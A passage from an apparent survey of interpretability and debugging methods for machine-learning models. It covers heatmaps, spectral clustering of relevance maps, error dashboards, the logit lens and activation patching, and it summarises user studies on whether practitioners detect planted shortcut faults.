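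2. It shrinks the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. It groups heatmaps with similar patterns by spectral clustering, a method that treats similar items as linked and looks for groups with few links between them.
4. It uses numbers from the clustering, called eigenvalues, to estimate how many groups are clearly separate. A large jump from one eigenvalue to the next suggests distinct groups.
5. A person looks at the photographs and heatmaps in each group.

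For horses, SpRAy found four groups. The relevance was on the horse and rider in one group, on wooden hurdles and other riding equipment in another, and on the mark in the remaining two, one of upright photographs and one of wide ones. The researchers already knew about the mark from individual heatmaps, so this result showed that SpRAy could recover a known fault.

SpRAy also revealed a new fault, this time in the neural network. The network accepted only square images, so a program had filled the edges of the photographs by repeating their border pixels. Around aeroplanes this usually produced plain blue strips, and the network had learned to use the strips as a sign of an aeroplane. The researchers had missed this when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes. When they changed how the program filled the edges, the network's output changed considerably.

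*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) later extended the approach, using related heatmaps to show that shortcuts are also widespread in models trained without labels, which developers often build other models on. Anders and colleagues repeated the horse analysis with their own software. In a projection, the heatmaps of birds formed one fairly even cloud, while those of horses had several outlying clusters, each from images with a slightly different copyright notice.

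They also planted a shortcut to see whether the clusters would reveal it. They trained networks to distinguish two classes of small photographs, adding a grey square to the corner of half the images in one class. When they moved the square to the other class in the test images, accuracy fell in every case, so the networks had learned the shortcut. The heatmaps formed more clearly separate clusters for some of these networks, but not consistently. The absence of separate clusters is therefore weak evidence that a model has no shortcuts.

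### From lists of mistakes to dashboards

A developer who doesn't yet suspect a particular fault can begin with a list of the model's mistakes on test data, sorted by confidence. For example, the model might give 99% to "7" for an image labelled "1". If the image plainly shows a 7, the label is wrong. If the label is right, the developer can look for something in the image that might have misled the model. The list shows individual mistakes well but makes it hard to see what hundreds of them have in common.

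Krause, Dasgupta and colleagues (2017), in *A Workflow for Visual Diagnostics of Binary Classifiers using Instance-Level Explanations*, used three linked displays to find faults in classifiers. They worked with a medical centre on models that predicted from patients' medications whether the hospital would admit them. The first display shows how the prediction scores are distributed among correct and incorrect predictions. The second groups patients by the smallest set of medications whose removal from their records would change the prediction, and shows the accuracy for each group. The third shows the individual records in a group, so the user can compare patients who had different outcomes even though their predictions depended on the same medications.

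Photographs don't come with ready-made features, such as a patient's medications. An engineer at a technology company described a food detector that did badly on some photographs of burgers. Those photographs all contained other dishes too, and it was unclear whether the fries, the bread, both or neither caused the errors. Yuan, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *VibE*, report this case from their interviews with seven engineers and present a dashboard for investigating such cases.

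VibE uses CLIP, a model that converts images and phrases into lists of 512 numbers, so that an image and a phrase that describes it have similar lists. This lets the dashboard group similar images without labels and search them by phrase. To suggest causes of error, the dashboard gives a language model captions of the ten worst and ten best images in a group and asks for ten differences, then ranks these by how well each separates the worst images from the best.

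In one test session, an engineer examined Zero123++, a model that takes one photograph of an object and generates views of it from other angles. The test set contained 1,030 scanned household objects, and the error measured how different the generated views looked from the real ones.

| What the engineer saw | What the engineer decided | What the engineer did |
|---|---|---|
| A scatterplot of all objects, coloured by error, with bad areas among colourful boxes and toys | To look for groups of similar objects | Divided the objects into 20 clusters and ranked them by error |
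| High errors in Cluster 19, which held containers | To examine this cluster more closely | Opened the worst object and checked every generated view |
| Wrong shapes from several angles, and a suggestion from VibE about objects with holes or cutouts | That holes might be the cause | Searched for such objects, found few in Cluster 19, and narrowed the search to "plant container with hole" |
| 22 search results, seven of them in Cluster 19, including its worst objects | To check whether these pots explained the cluster's high error | Compared the cluster's average error with and without them |
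| An average no longer significantly higher than that of the whole dataset | That the pots accounted for the high error | Went on to Cluster 10, which had similar containers |

The session shows that a dashboard can help an engineer turn a vague impression into a specific hypothesis within minutes, but the evidence for this hypothesis is weak. Removing a cluster's worst objects lowers its average error whatever those objects have in common, and the engineer chose the search phrase after seeing which objects were worst. A second engineer, who knew the model better, used the same dashboard and blamed the camera angle when a toy car with a bunny on top came out badly, because the input photograph showed it from below. The researchers had chosen the input angles at random, so unlucky angles could also explain some of the errors on the pots. The engineers could separate the two explanations by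 filling in the holes digitally and running the model again with the same angle.

Another engineer used VibE on a model that compresses and reconstructs photographs of faces. The summary of the worst cluster mentioned headscarves and glasses, but most of its photographs showed the same woman, so the fault might have been specific to her. The engineer therefore searched all 19,867 test photographs for "headscarf, hat" and then for "glasses". Both groups had significantly higher errors than the dataset as a whole, and in one case the model had turned a red hat into red hair. This is better evidence than the result for the pots because it comes from a search well beyond the cluster that suggested the idea.

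### Reading and swapping a language model's states

A language model's mistakes can also be traced through its layers. Each layer updates a list of numbers, called a state, for every token in the prompt. Normally the model converts only the final layer's states into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens, which *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) traces to work from 2020, applies the same conversion to earlier layers:

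p = softmax(W × h)

Here h is the state at one layer and token, after a standard rescaling, and W is the table of weights the model uses for its final conversion. The result is usually a grid with a row for each prompt token and a column for each layer. Each cell shows the most probable next token at that stage.

Lincroft and colleagues use two prompts in PatchLens, one about the Eiffel Tower and one about the Colosseum. In the first, the state for "Tower" at layer 20 ranks "France" first and "Paris" third, so it contains information about the tower's location. The grid does not show whether the model uses that information. Later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and information the model uses may never appear among the top tokens.

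Activation patching tests whether a state affects the answer, and requires three runs:

1. The model processes the Eiffel Tower prompt and answers "Paris", while a program saves its states.
2. The model processes "The Colosseum is in the city of" and answers "Rome".
3. The model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the program replaces one state with the saved state for "Tower" from the same layer.

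The third run, which uses the state from layer 20, produces "Paris". Only that state differed between the second and third runs, so replacing it was enough to change the answer. If the answer had stayed "Rome", the relevant information would have been elsewhere. Researchers usually repeat the test for many layers, tokens and pairs of prompts.

The logit lens, heatmaps and error dashboards are only ways to observe a model, while patching is a way to intervene in it. The corresponding intervention for heatmaps and dashboards is to edit the input, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the photographer's mark.

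*Fragile Reasoning* (2026) combines both approaches to study questions that a model answers correctly in one wording but not in another with the same meaning. The researchers use the logit lens to find the first layer at which the runs on the two wordings favour different tokens. They then patch states from the correct run into the incorrect one, layer by layer. If this often restores the right answer, the fault is in a particular place, and if it rarely does, the fault is spread through the model. They also switch off individual parts of each layer to see whether the error disappears.

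A display of a model's internal states helped Anthropic trace a fault to training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes a method that trains Claude to explain its own internal states, so the display consists of sentences instead of single tokens. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, the explanations for one such prompt described the user as probably a native Russian speaker. The researchers suspected that the training data included English prompts paired with foreign-language replies, and later found such data. Anthropic states that this data caused the behaviour.

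The case is persuasive because the display led to a prediction about the training data that researchers could check independently of the display. It is weaker evidence of how often the method succeeds. In a separate test, AI agents had to find out why a deliberately flawed model behaved as it did. Agents using the method identified the cause in 12% of runs, while agents with other tools almost never did.

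### From suspicion to repair

A full debugging cycle has five steps: observation, hypothesis, intervention, repair and retest. With the horse classifier, the heatmap was the observation, reliance on the mark was the hypothesis, and editing the photographs was the intervention. Developers often skip the intervention. The engineers Yuan and colleagues interviewed seldom tested their hypotheses before changing the model or requesting more data. Even if the change helps, they may not know whether the hypothesis was right, and if it doesn't, they have wasted time on it.

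A developer could repair the horse classifier by cropping the marks out of the training photographs, or pasting them onto photographs of every class so that they no longer predict "horse", and then retraining it. Faults inside a language model can be harder to repair. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) studied 144 cases that physicians had judged hazardous. The language model Qwen 2.5 7B recognised 65 of them and missed 79. The researchers used the logit lens to find the layer where the model's ranking of words such as "emergency" differed most between the recognised and missed cases. They then shifted the model's internal states for the missed cases towards those for the recognised ones. The paper concludes that such methods could not correct the errors, even though the model's internal states distinguished hazardous cases almost perfectly.

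The retest needs different data from the original test. The PASCAL VOC test photographs contain the same marks as the training photographs, so a repaired horse classifier might score worse on them because it no longer uses the mark as a clue. A fair retest would use horse photographs without the mark and photographs of other things with it. The developer should also draw new heatmaps, since a classifier that can no longer use the mark may rely more on the hurdles.

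Retesting a weak subgroup requires new examples. If a developer picks the worst of 20 clusters, part of its high error is probably due to chance, so a new sample of similar images would tend to have a lower error even if the repair had done nothing. Running the old and the repaired model on the same new images avoids this problem.

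## Whether heatmaps reveal faults and whether practitioners find them

A heatmap exposes a shortcut, such as the photographer's mark on the horse pictures, only if it depends on what the model learned and the person looking at it notices that something is wrong. Either condition can fail without the other. Researchers test the heatmaps by comparing those produced for models with known differences. To test whether people notice faults, they plant one in a model and ask participants to judge the model.

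### Networks with scrambled weights

A network's weights hold everything it has learned from its training data. If a program replaces them with random numbers, the network knows nothing, and its heatmaps ought to change. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) turned this idea into a test and illustrated it with a model that has two features:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The gradient of this model is (w₁, w₂), so new weights always give a new explanation. In a deep network, it is less obvious whether new weights change the explanation. One version of the test randomises the network layer by layer, from the output back towards the input, and compares the heatmaps at each stage.

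Plain gradient heatmaps changed a great deal when the network's layers were randomized. Heatmaps from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, hardly changed even when every layer was random. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) concludes that guided backpropagation seems to depend little on the model, and treats passing this test as a minimum requirement for any method.

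The 2018 paper also included a test of networks trained on random labels, which could teach them nothing useful about the images. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), most methods drew very similar heatmaps of a handwritten 0 whether the network had learned from correct or random labels, and only two methods fully passed both tests. In some cases, heatmaps that looked alike differed when compared numerically, but that is little help to a developer who judges them by eye.

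*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replied that the choice of task can distort the result. When a picture contains one object on a plain background, any heatmap has little else to mark. The paper therefore used pictures containing a shape and a digit, and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. The heatmaps marked the object each network had to name, and they looked different for a random network. Even guided backpropagation passed this test. The paper accepts that a method is useless for debugging if its heatmaps do not depend on the model, so the disagreement is over which methods have that defect.

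### Shortcuts that the developer does not know about

Random weights are an extreme case, since a faulty model usually works well apart from one flaw. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained models with and without such a flaw to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, assess knee X-rays and identify dog breeds. They created the flaw by adding a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

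To confirm that a model relied on the shortcut, they added it to images the model had assigned to other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the shortcut's class. They called a model faulty if its predictions switched more than 85% of the time, and normal if they switched less than 10% of the time for every shortcut.

They then compared the heatmaps with an ideal heatmap that marks only the shortcut. Their similarity measure is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. These are the results for images with the hospital tag:

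| Method | Bone age, faulty model | Bone age, normal model | Dog breeds, faulty model | Dog breeds, normal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many slightly noisy copies of the image. All four methods marked the tag when the model relied on it, but they also marked it when the model did not. On dog breeds, the heatmaps of the faulty and normal models were almost indistinguishable, and the normal model's plain-gradient heatmaps came closer to the ideal picture of a fault. A developer who trusted these heatmaps might spend weeks repairing a sound model. With the blurred background, the methods did not reliably show the fault even when the researchers knew what to look for.

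A developer who doesn't know about the tag may look only at images without one. The researchers simulated this by comparing the two models' heatmaps on ordinary images, and concluded that the heatmaps would not alert anyone. This conclusion is less secure, because the heatmaps did differ on bone age. Their similarity was between 0.35 and 0.39 for three of the methods, which is weak by the researchers' own rule of thumb. Whether that should worry a developer depends on how much the heatmaps of two normal models differ.

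Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, addressed this problem by using many models. For each kind of shortcut, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not, all on simple computer-drawn shapes. They then trained a classifier on heatmaps from 140 of the networks to tell the two groups apart, and tested it on heatmaps from the remaining 60. Its accuracy was between 72% and 83% on one set of shapes and about 99% or higher on the other, compared with 50% for guessing. On the second set, it was almost as accurate with images that had no shortcut and belonged to unrelated classes, although their heatmaps contained nothing a person would obviously notice.

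Heatmaps can therefore contain information about a shortcut even when people cannot see it. But the classifier had been trained on dozens of networks with the same shortcut it was meant to detect, and a developer who could train those networks would already know the fault.

### Cats, dogs and a watermark

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested the horse story most directly. They made three training sets from 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, so it was a useful clue to the species. In the second, it appeared on half the pictures of each animal, so it did not help to identify the species. The third had no watermarks. They trained small convolutional networks on each set, repeating the training with five divisions of the data and five random starting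 points.

They measured performance by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen dog a higher "dog" score than a randomly chosen cat. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and ranking every dog above every cat gives 1.

| Watermarks in training | Tested with 80% of dogs, 20% of cats marked | Tested with half of each marked | Tested with none marked |
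|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The first row shows the shortcut. The model's performance fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated a dog, because marked cats now received high dog scores and unmarked dogs low ones. It did better with no watermarks, probably because their absence lowers every picture's dog score and so changes the ranking less.

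The researchers then used five attribution methods to draw heatmaps of the same test pictures with and without the watermark. For each heatmap, they divided the average attribution of the watermark's pixels by the average over the whole picture. A ratio of 1 means the watermark's pixels matter no more than the others. The ratio was around 1 for pictures without the watermark and around 2 for pictures with it, whichever set the model was trained on.

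To compare the influences on this ratio, they used R squared, the share of its variation that a given factor accounts for:

| Method | Watermark present in the test picture | Watermark a clue in training, compared with half of each |
|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 45% | 2% |
| Integrated gradients | 64% | 2% |
| Gradient SHAP | 63% | 2% |
| LRP, epsilon rule | 67% | 3% |
| LRP, alpha-beta rule | 54% | 3% |

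Deconvolution is an early relative of guided backpropagation, and Gradient SHAP approximates Shapley values with gradients. A developer who saw the bright watermark in these heatmaps would suspect a shortcut in all three models, but only one has it. The heatmaps also resembled the output of a Laplace filter, a standard formula that marks edges in an image without using any model.

Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with the colour scale reversed, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels. The pictures contained the same information and the networks learned about equally well. With Gradient SHAP and one version of LRP, the watermark now lowered the ratio instead of raising it, so for these methods the watermark's apparent importance depended on how the file stored brightness.

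Another experiment used 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles. The researchers darkened half of the animal pictures and brightened half of the vehicle pictures, so the model could use lightness, a clue with no edges, to tell the classes apart. The model's AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when lightness stopped being a clue. Four of the five methods gave lightness more importance in bright pictures and less in dark ones, regardless of how the model was trained. The fifth, deconvolution, gave lightness extra importance in altered pictures only for the model that had learned the clue, which is what a developer would want.

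The paper concludes that heatmaps mainly reflect how much a feature stands out in the picture, and recommends re-examining earlier successes, including the horse classifier.

### How far the watermark result reaches

The ratio leaves out part of what a heatmap can show, because Clark and colleagues took the absolute value of each attribution before averaging, so evidence against "dog" counted the same as evidence for it. Suppose a watermark has four pixels. Their attributions might be +2, +2, +2 and +2 in a model with the shortcut, and +2, −2, +2 and −2 in a model without it. The average absolute value is 2 in both models, but the sums are 8 and 0. Heatmaps that keep the signs might separate the models better than these figures suggest. The code is public, so this would be easy to check.

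Arithmetic also partly explains the colour reversal. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives large attributions to pixels with high values, and another baseline would give a different result. But this cannot explain why Deconvolution and the alpha-beta rule marked the watermark under both colour scales.

The networks had only three convolutional layers, and the attribution methods ran on their default settings, which may not suit LRP. Clark and colleagues argue that nobody can choose settings by how well the heatmaps mark a shortcut without knowing what the shortcut is.

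The comparison of percentages is also somewhat uneven. A watermark is either present in a test picture or absent, while the training sets differed only in how strongly the watermark was correlated with dogs. A model that relied on it completely might produce more distinctive heatmaps. But the bone-age and dog-breed models from 2022 did rely heavily on their shortcuts, and the normal models' heatmaps still highlighted the tag.

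A feature can affect a prediction without being a shortcut. If a translucent watermark brightens part of a dog's ear, a good model may use the rest of the watermark to work out how much brightness to subtract. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. A heatmap that marked it would correctly show what the model used, but a developer who took it for a shortcut would be wrong. Clark and colleagues considered this explanation and expected it to produce higher ratios in models trained with watermarks on half of each class than in models trained without any. They found the reverse. The heatmaps for the models trained without watermarks may still have been partly right, because adding watermarks to half the pictures lowered those models' AUROC from 0.90 to 0.87.

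The experiment is strong evidence that a bright patch on a heatmap does not identify a shortcut. It is weaker evidence that heatmaps do not depend on the model, because the networks that named shapes or digits produced different heatmaps of the same pictures. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, also changed the heatmaps by changing the training. When they trained networks to resist small alterations designed to mislead them, the heatmaps concentrated on fewer pixels.

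All five methods gave the watermark slightly more importance when it had been a clue than when it had been on half of each class. This difference was consistent across the 1,440 test pictures but far too small to see in one heatmap. To detect it by comparing models, a developer would need a second model trained with the watermark spread evenly over the classes, so they would already have to suspect the watermark. The more obvious comparison, with a model that has never seen a watermark, would be misleading, because the methods gave the watermark the most importance in those models.

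Editing the pictures reveals faults much better than heatmaps do. Adding the hospital tag changed over 85% of a faulty model's predictions and under 10% of a normal model's, whereas the two models' heatmaps overlapped. In the watermark experiment, too, the fall in AUROC on altered test sets exposed the shortcut. The horse classifier remains a valid example despite the criticism, because removing the copyright notice made it stop recognising horses. Lapuschkin and colleagues used its heatmaps to decide what to edit, but a person can also spot a copyright notice by looking at the photographs. Heatmaps are worth having only if they help people find more faults.

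### What people see in a heatmap

Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, found that the way a heatmap is drawn affects how people judge it. They asked people whether a heatmap matched an object in a photograph, and varied the drawing from a plain outline of the important area to a continuous colour scale. People were also more willing to accept a heatmap that spread beyond the object than one that covered too little of it. Users could therefore miss a model's reliance on the background, because a heatmap covering both a boat and the water around it may look satisfactory.

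As part of their heatmap experiments, Adebayo and colleagues studied 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some classifiers were normal and some relied on a shortcut. The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts but not the other. In a control condition, participants saw only the model's predictions.

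| Shown to participants | Normal model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmaps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The figures are median ratings. Concept scores measure how much a prediction depends on a feature the user names, such as stripes. The researchers concluded that only concept scores led people to reject the faulty model, and only when those people had been warned.

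The ratings in the table favour heatmaps slightly more than this conclusion suggests. Without a warning, people who saw only predictions gave both models a 4, while those who saw heatmaps gave the faulty model a 3. The heatmaps made them more cautious about the faulty model, but not enough to reject it. The ratings also don't show whether anyone identified the shortcut or merely disliked an untidy heatmap.

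### Debugging a bird classifier

Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) ran a more realistic test in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*. They gave 18 machine learning practitioners an hour each to examine a classifier of ten bird species, supposedly built by an intern, and decide whether it was ready for use and what needed improving. The researchers had planted several faults through their choice of training photographs. For example, every training picture of a Gila woodpecker contained a cactus, and the model had learned to recognise pine grosbeaks by their red colour, although the females are yellow.

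The practitioners used an interactive tool that showed which species the model confused, along with the photographs behind each kind of error and their heatmaps. It also named features the model used, such as "cactus", and gave the share of pictures in which the model used each one. The researchers had compiled this list by paying people to describe what the heatmaps marked. A reference page explained which features an ornithologist would use.

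A participant earned one point for identifying a fault and proposing a suitable repair, and half a point for identifying the fault alone. Two thirds of the participants identified faults. The average score was 3.5 points, and the best participants scored 7. Participants combined the kinds of explanation, for instance by forming a suspicion from a few heatmaps and checking it against the list of features. They proposed specific repairs, such as splitting the pine grosbeaks into two classes by sex.

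The study shows what practitioners can do with such a tool, but there are several reasons not to credit the heatmaps with the results. Nobody worked without explanations, and anyone who looks through the training data can see that every photograph of one species contains a cactus. The researchers also steered the discussion to four specific errors after a period of free exploration. Participants didn't think to look for faults behind correct predictions until the researchers prompted them, yet developers need heatmaps most for finding shortcuts that still give the right answer. The paper's plots leave out three experienced participants who each found fewer than two faults because they did not want to search by examining features.

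Some participants also drew wrong conclusions from the tool. Several assumed that anything the heatmap marked on a correctly classified picture was a proper feature, and so misjudged the features behind the errors. Others settled on an explanation after a few pictures and proposed a repair for a fault that did not exist. Since every participant examined the same faulty model, the study cannot show how often they would have reported faults in a sound one.

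Practitioners without such a tool also miss faults. In *Faulty or Ready?*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 practitioners about a hypothetical model. The practitioners overlooked certain kinds of failure and mostly did not use tools from research. A fair control group would therefore find some faults, but not all of them.

### Judging concepts instead of pixels

A heatmap marks an area of a picture, and the viewer has to work out what it means. A concept bottleneck model builds this step in by first scoring the picture for a set of concepts, such as "hooked beak" or "beach", and then predicting the class from those scores alone. A person can read the list and remove the concepts that have nothing to do with the task.

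Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, tried this with six graduate students in computer science. One of their datasets, Waterbirds, has artificial backgrounds that place most waterbirds over water and most landbirds over land. The other contains cats and dogs, which appear indoors at different rates. The students flagged concepts in two kinds of model, one that showed each concept as ten image patches and one that described it in words.

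With image patches, pairs of students agreed on 98% of the concepts in Waterbirds and 82% in the cat and dog data. With words, they agreed on only 51% and 45%. The researchers then repaired the models and measured their accuracy on the worst group, such as waterbirds over land.

| Model and dataset | Original | Flagged concepts removed | Removed, then retrained with the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
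| Image patches, Waterbirds | 71.9% | 74.4% | 79.4% |
| Image patches, cats and dogs | 52.4% | 55.0% | 57.3% |
| Words, Waterbirds | 25.8% | 13.9% | 51.9% |
| Words, cats and dogs | 84.5% | 73.9% | 89.3% |

Removing concepts from the word-based models made them worse, probably because little useful information remained. The new method uses the flagged concepts to find training pictures that fit the shortcut, then gives those pictures less weight and alters some of them. With this method, the students' choices improved all four models, but results for the word-based model on Waterbirds varied widely between sessions.

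The task was much easier than finding an unknown fault. The instructions explained shortcuts with the example of a model that recognises wolves by snow, and the researchers had added suspicious items to the list of words. People need little insight into the model to strike out "beach" from a description of a bird. GPT-3.5, a language model that was already old by then, made the same judgements from the names of the concepts alone. Retraining based on its choices gave 58.3% on Waterbirds and 87.5% on cats and dogs, close to the students' results. No one was given a model without a shortcut, so the sessions do not show how often people would strike out a useful concept.

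### Developers and housing data

The least encouraging result comes from the University of Munich, where Weber (2025), in *Explainability for Embedding AI*, asked 14 computer science students and 7 professionals or researchers to check a model of California house prices. The participants used two common tools, SHAP and LIME. SHAP charts the Shapley value of each feature. LIME fits a simple model around a single prediction to estimate what each feature contributed.

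Weber planted two faults in the data. One replaced the income figure in a quarter of the records for expensive houses. The other swapped the labels of longitude and the number of households, so latitude appeared very important to the price and longitude appeared hardly to matter. Two participants found one of the faults with SHAP, and one found a fault with LIME. Yet participants reported high confidence in the model and felt they understood it.

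The study was a short online survey with charts of tabular data, so it provides little evidence about heatmaps of photographs or about experienced developers with time to explore. It had no comparison group without explanations. Participants also saw an unaltered version of the data, so false alarms could have been counted, but the paper does not report the number. The contrast with the bird classifier may come from the participants, the tools or the researcher who sat beside the practitioners and asked questions.

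The high confidence is a reason for caution about studies that measure only opinions. Bhusal and colleagues showed heatmaps to 65 people, who found those from the researchers' modified training method more sufficient and trustworthy. But none of them had to find a fault, and the Munich participants were also satisfied with explanations in which they had missed one.

### An experiment that could settle the question

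The study of 200 people comes closest to a proper test because it had models with planted faults, normal models for comparison, participants who did not know about the faults, and a control group. A better version would recruit working developers and ask them to name the fault instead of rating the model. Everyone would get the photographs, the predictions and the table of errors, and could edit pictures and run the model again. Only some would also get heatmaps. Another group could get the output of an edge filter labelled as a heatmap, to test whether any benefit came from information about the model or just from having part of the picture pointed out.

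Half the models should have no planted fault, because false alarms can cancel out the benefit of finding real faults. Suppose one model in ten has a shortcut, and developers with heatmaps report a shortcut in 60% of the faulty models and 20% of the sound ones. Out of 100 models, they would flag 6 faulty and 18 sound, so three quarters of their reports would be wrong.

The groups would also have to be larger than in most of these studies. If 30% of developers found the fault without heatmaps and 50% with them, the experiment would need about 93 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With nine in each group, it would usually miss even an improvement of that size.

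## Why most of these tools assume knowledge of AI

Most of the people who looked for planted faults in these experiments build models professionally or are learning to. Designers of visual tools also ask model developers what they need and test the tools on a few of them, so people often need technical knowledge to read the finished charts and access to the model to act on them.

### Designed with developers

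Subramonyam and Hullman (2023) examined how researchers design and test visual tools for machine learning in *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?*. They collected 414 papers and kept 76 that proposed an interactive tool for changing a model, stated design goals, and included some form of evaluation. They then read 52 of these closely, taking two to three hours per paper.

In 40 of the 52 papers, the designers consulted experts about what the tool should do. Machine learning experts took part in 26 papers, domain experts in five and data analysts in two. Only five papers involved both machine learning and domain experts, although many of the tools required both kinds of knowledge. The expert groups had 2 to 20 members, and in three papers the experts were the authors themselves.

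The sample leans towards developers because Subramonyam and Hullman left out papers about using finished models or judging their fairness. The figures therefore probably overstate how much developers dominate visual explanation as a whole.

Almost none of the papers listed what users had to know, so Subramonyam and Hullman inferred it from the design goals. Eleven papers assumed knowledge of machine learning, 14 assumed familiarity with the data, and eight assumed knowledge of the subject. Ten assumed that users could diagnose a model, for instance by removing part of a network to see what changed. One paper's intended user was a domain expert "not conversant with complex modeling techniques", yet its tool displayed residuals (the differences between predictions and true values) and parameter weights. Designers who use such terms every day may not notice that a doctor might struggle with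 them.

### Tested on a few experts

All 52 papers supported their tool with case studies, usually one to three examples of somebody using it to notice something about a model. Thirty-four also collected users' opinions, but only eight measured how well people performed with the tool or its charts. In several papers, the people who tried the tool were experts who had advised on its design. They already knew what the charts meant, so their success is weak evidence that newcomers would succeed.

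Many papers also claimed more than they tested. In 27 of them, somebody acted on what the tool showed, for example by correcting training labels or changing a network's layers. Only 19 described or measured the effect on the model. Many demonstrations used familiar datasets such as ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and MNIST, where researchers already knew what patterns to expect. Subramonyam and Hullman compare a successful example to an existence proof because it shows that a tool can help. Showing that the tool helps on average would require more cases and a comparison with what experts achieve without it.

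*Understanding How Humans Inject Knowledge into Machine Learning Workflows through Visual Analytics* (Xing, Beaucamp and colleagues, July 2026), a larger survey, reached a more favourable conclusion. Xing and colleagues describe it as covering over 200 papers, of which 184 remained after screening. All came from ten years of IEEE VIS, the main conference on visualisation. In 60.3% of them, people used the tool to change something, such as a training setting or a label. In another 12.5%, they made the change outside the tool, and the rest reported no action or only a possible one.

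Xing and colleagues call this "unequivocal evidence" for the merits of visual analytics. But they recorded whether a paper reported an action, without checking whether the action had improved the model. The smaller survey's count of 19 out of 52 papers is better evidence on that point.

The 2026 survey is more informative about who the tools are for. Of its 184 papers, 64.1% dealt only with developing models, 20.1% only with using finished ones, and 15.8% with both. The share only about development fell from about 80% in 2016–18 to about 50% in 2022–25. End users were a main audience in almost half of the 2024 and 2025 papers that dealt with finished models.

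Kleinau, Preim and Meuschke (2025) followed the older pattern and built *FINCH* for machine learning experts. It shows how several features jointly affect a prediction. Suppose a model predicts few bicycle rentals for a winter weekend. The user starts with a curve of the average prediction for each hour of the day, which peaks at rush hour. Adding "weekend" produces a second curve from weekend records alone, and the commuter peaks disappear. Adding "winter" narrows the records to winter weekends.

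The tool's requirements came from earlier research and from discussions with three machine learning experts. The designers made the curves resemble partial dependence plots, a standard chart of how the average prediction changes with one feature, so that experts could switch easily between the two. Five machine learning experts, one of whom had helped set the requirements, then tested the tool and gave it 82 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire.

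Even so, all five struggled with a view that separates main effects from interaction effects. If winter lowers predictions by 30 rentals on average but by 45 at eight in the morning, the main effect is 30 and the interaction effect at that hour is the other 15. Three eventually felt they understood the view. One participant thought a band labelled "uncertainty" showed the model's uncertainty about its prediction, but it showed how widely the predictions spread around their average. These charts confused people with a general knowledge of machine learning, and would probably have confused people without it more.

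### What each picture requires

The four kinds of picture call for different knowledge. The table gives one error for each, although readers can make others.

| Picture | Error | What the reader must know |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability diagram | Treating every dot below the diagonal as proof of overconfidence | Accuracy measured on a few cases varies by chance |
| Decision map | Assuming that a pixel next to a data point stands for a similar input | The inverse projection can give that pixel an input far from the data |
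| Heatmap | Taking a bright watermark for a shortcut | Attribution methods also highlight conspicuous features that the model has not learned to rely on |
| Logit lens | Concluding that a layer whose tokens look irrelevant contains no relevant information | The conversion into tokens expects the format of the final layer |

Reading a reliability diagram mainly requires knowledge of statistics. Suppose a bin holds 20 cases with a confidence of 90%, and the model is right on 16 of them. The dot lies ten points below the diagonal, but a perfectly calibrated model would get 16 or fewer right about 13% of the time. A hospital statistician with no training in AI could recognise that the gap might be due to chance, provided the chart gave the number of cases.

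Reading a decision map requires some understanding of projections. Wang, Machado and Telea measured how far each pixel's artificial input was from the nearest training example. On one map of clothing pictures, the distance was large in an area that contained a whole cluster of data points. On a map of smartphone recordings, a region without data points represented inputs far from any recording, possibly because the method had to fill a square image. The colours of an ordinary map don't distinguish these areas from reliable ones.

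With heatmaps, the reader has to know how attribution methods behave on models without the fault, as in the experiments with watermarks on cats and dogs. Readers can make a more basic mistake with other attribution charts. *Enhancing XAI Interpretation through a Reverse Mapping from Insights to Visualizations* (Nuthalapati, Hinds and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a reader who looks for a feature's value in the position of a mark when the chart shows it by colour. Avoiding this mistake takes practice with charts but no knowledge of AI.

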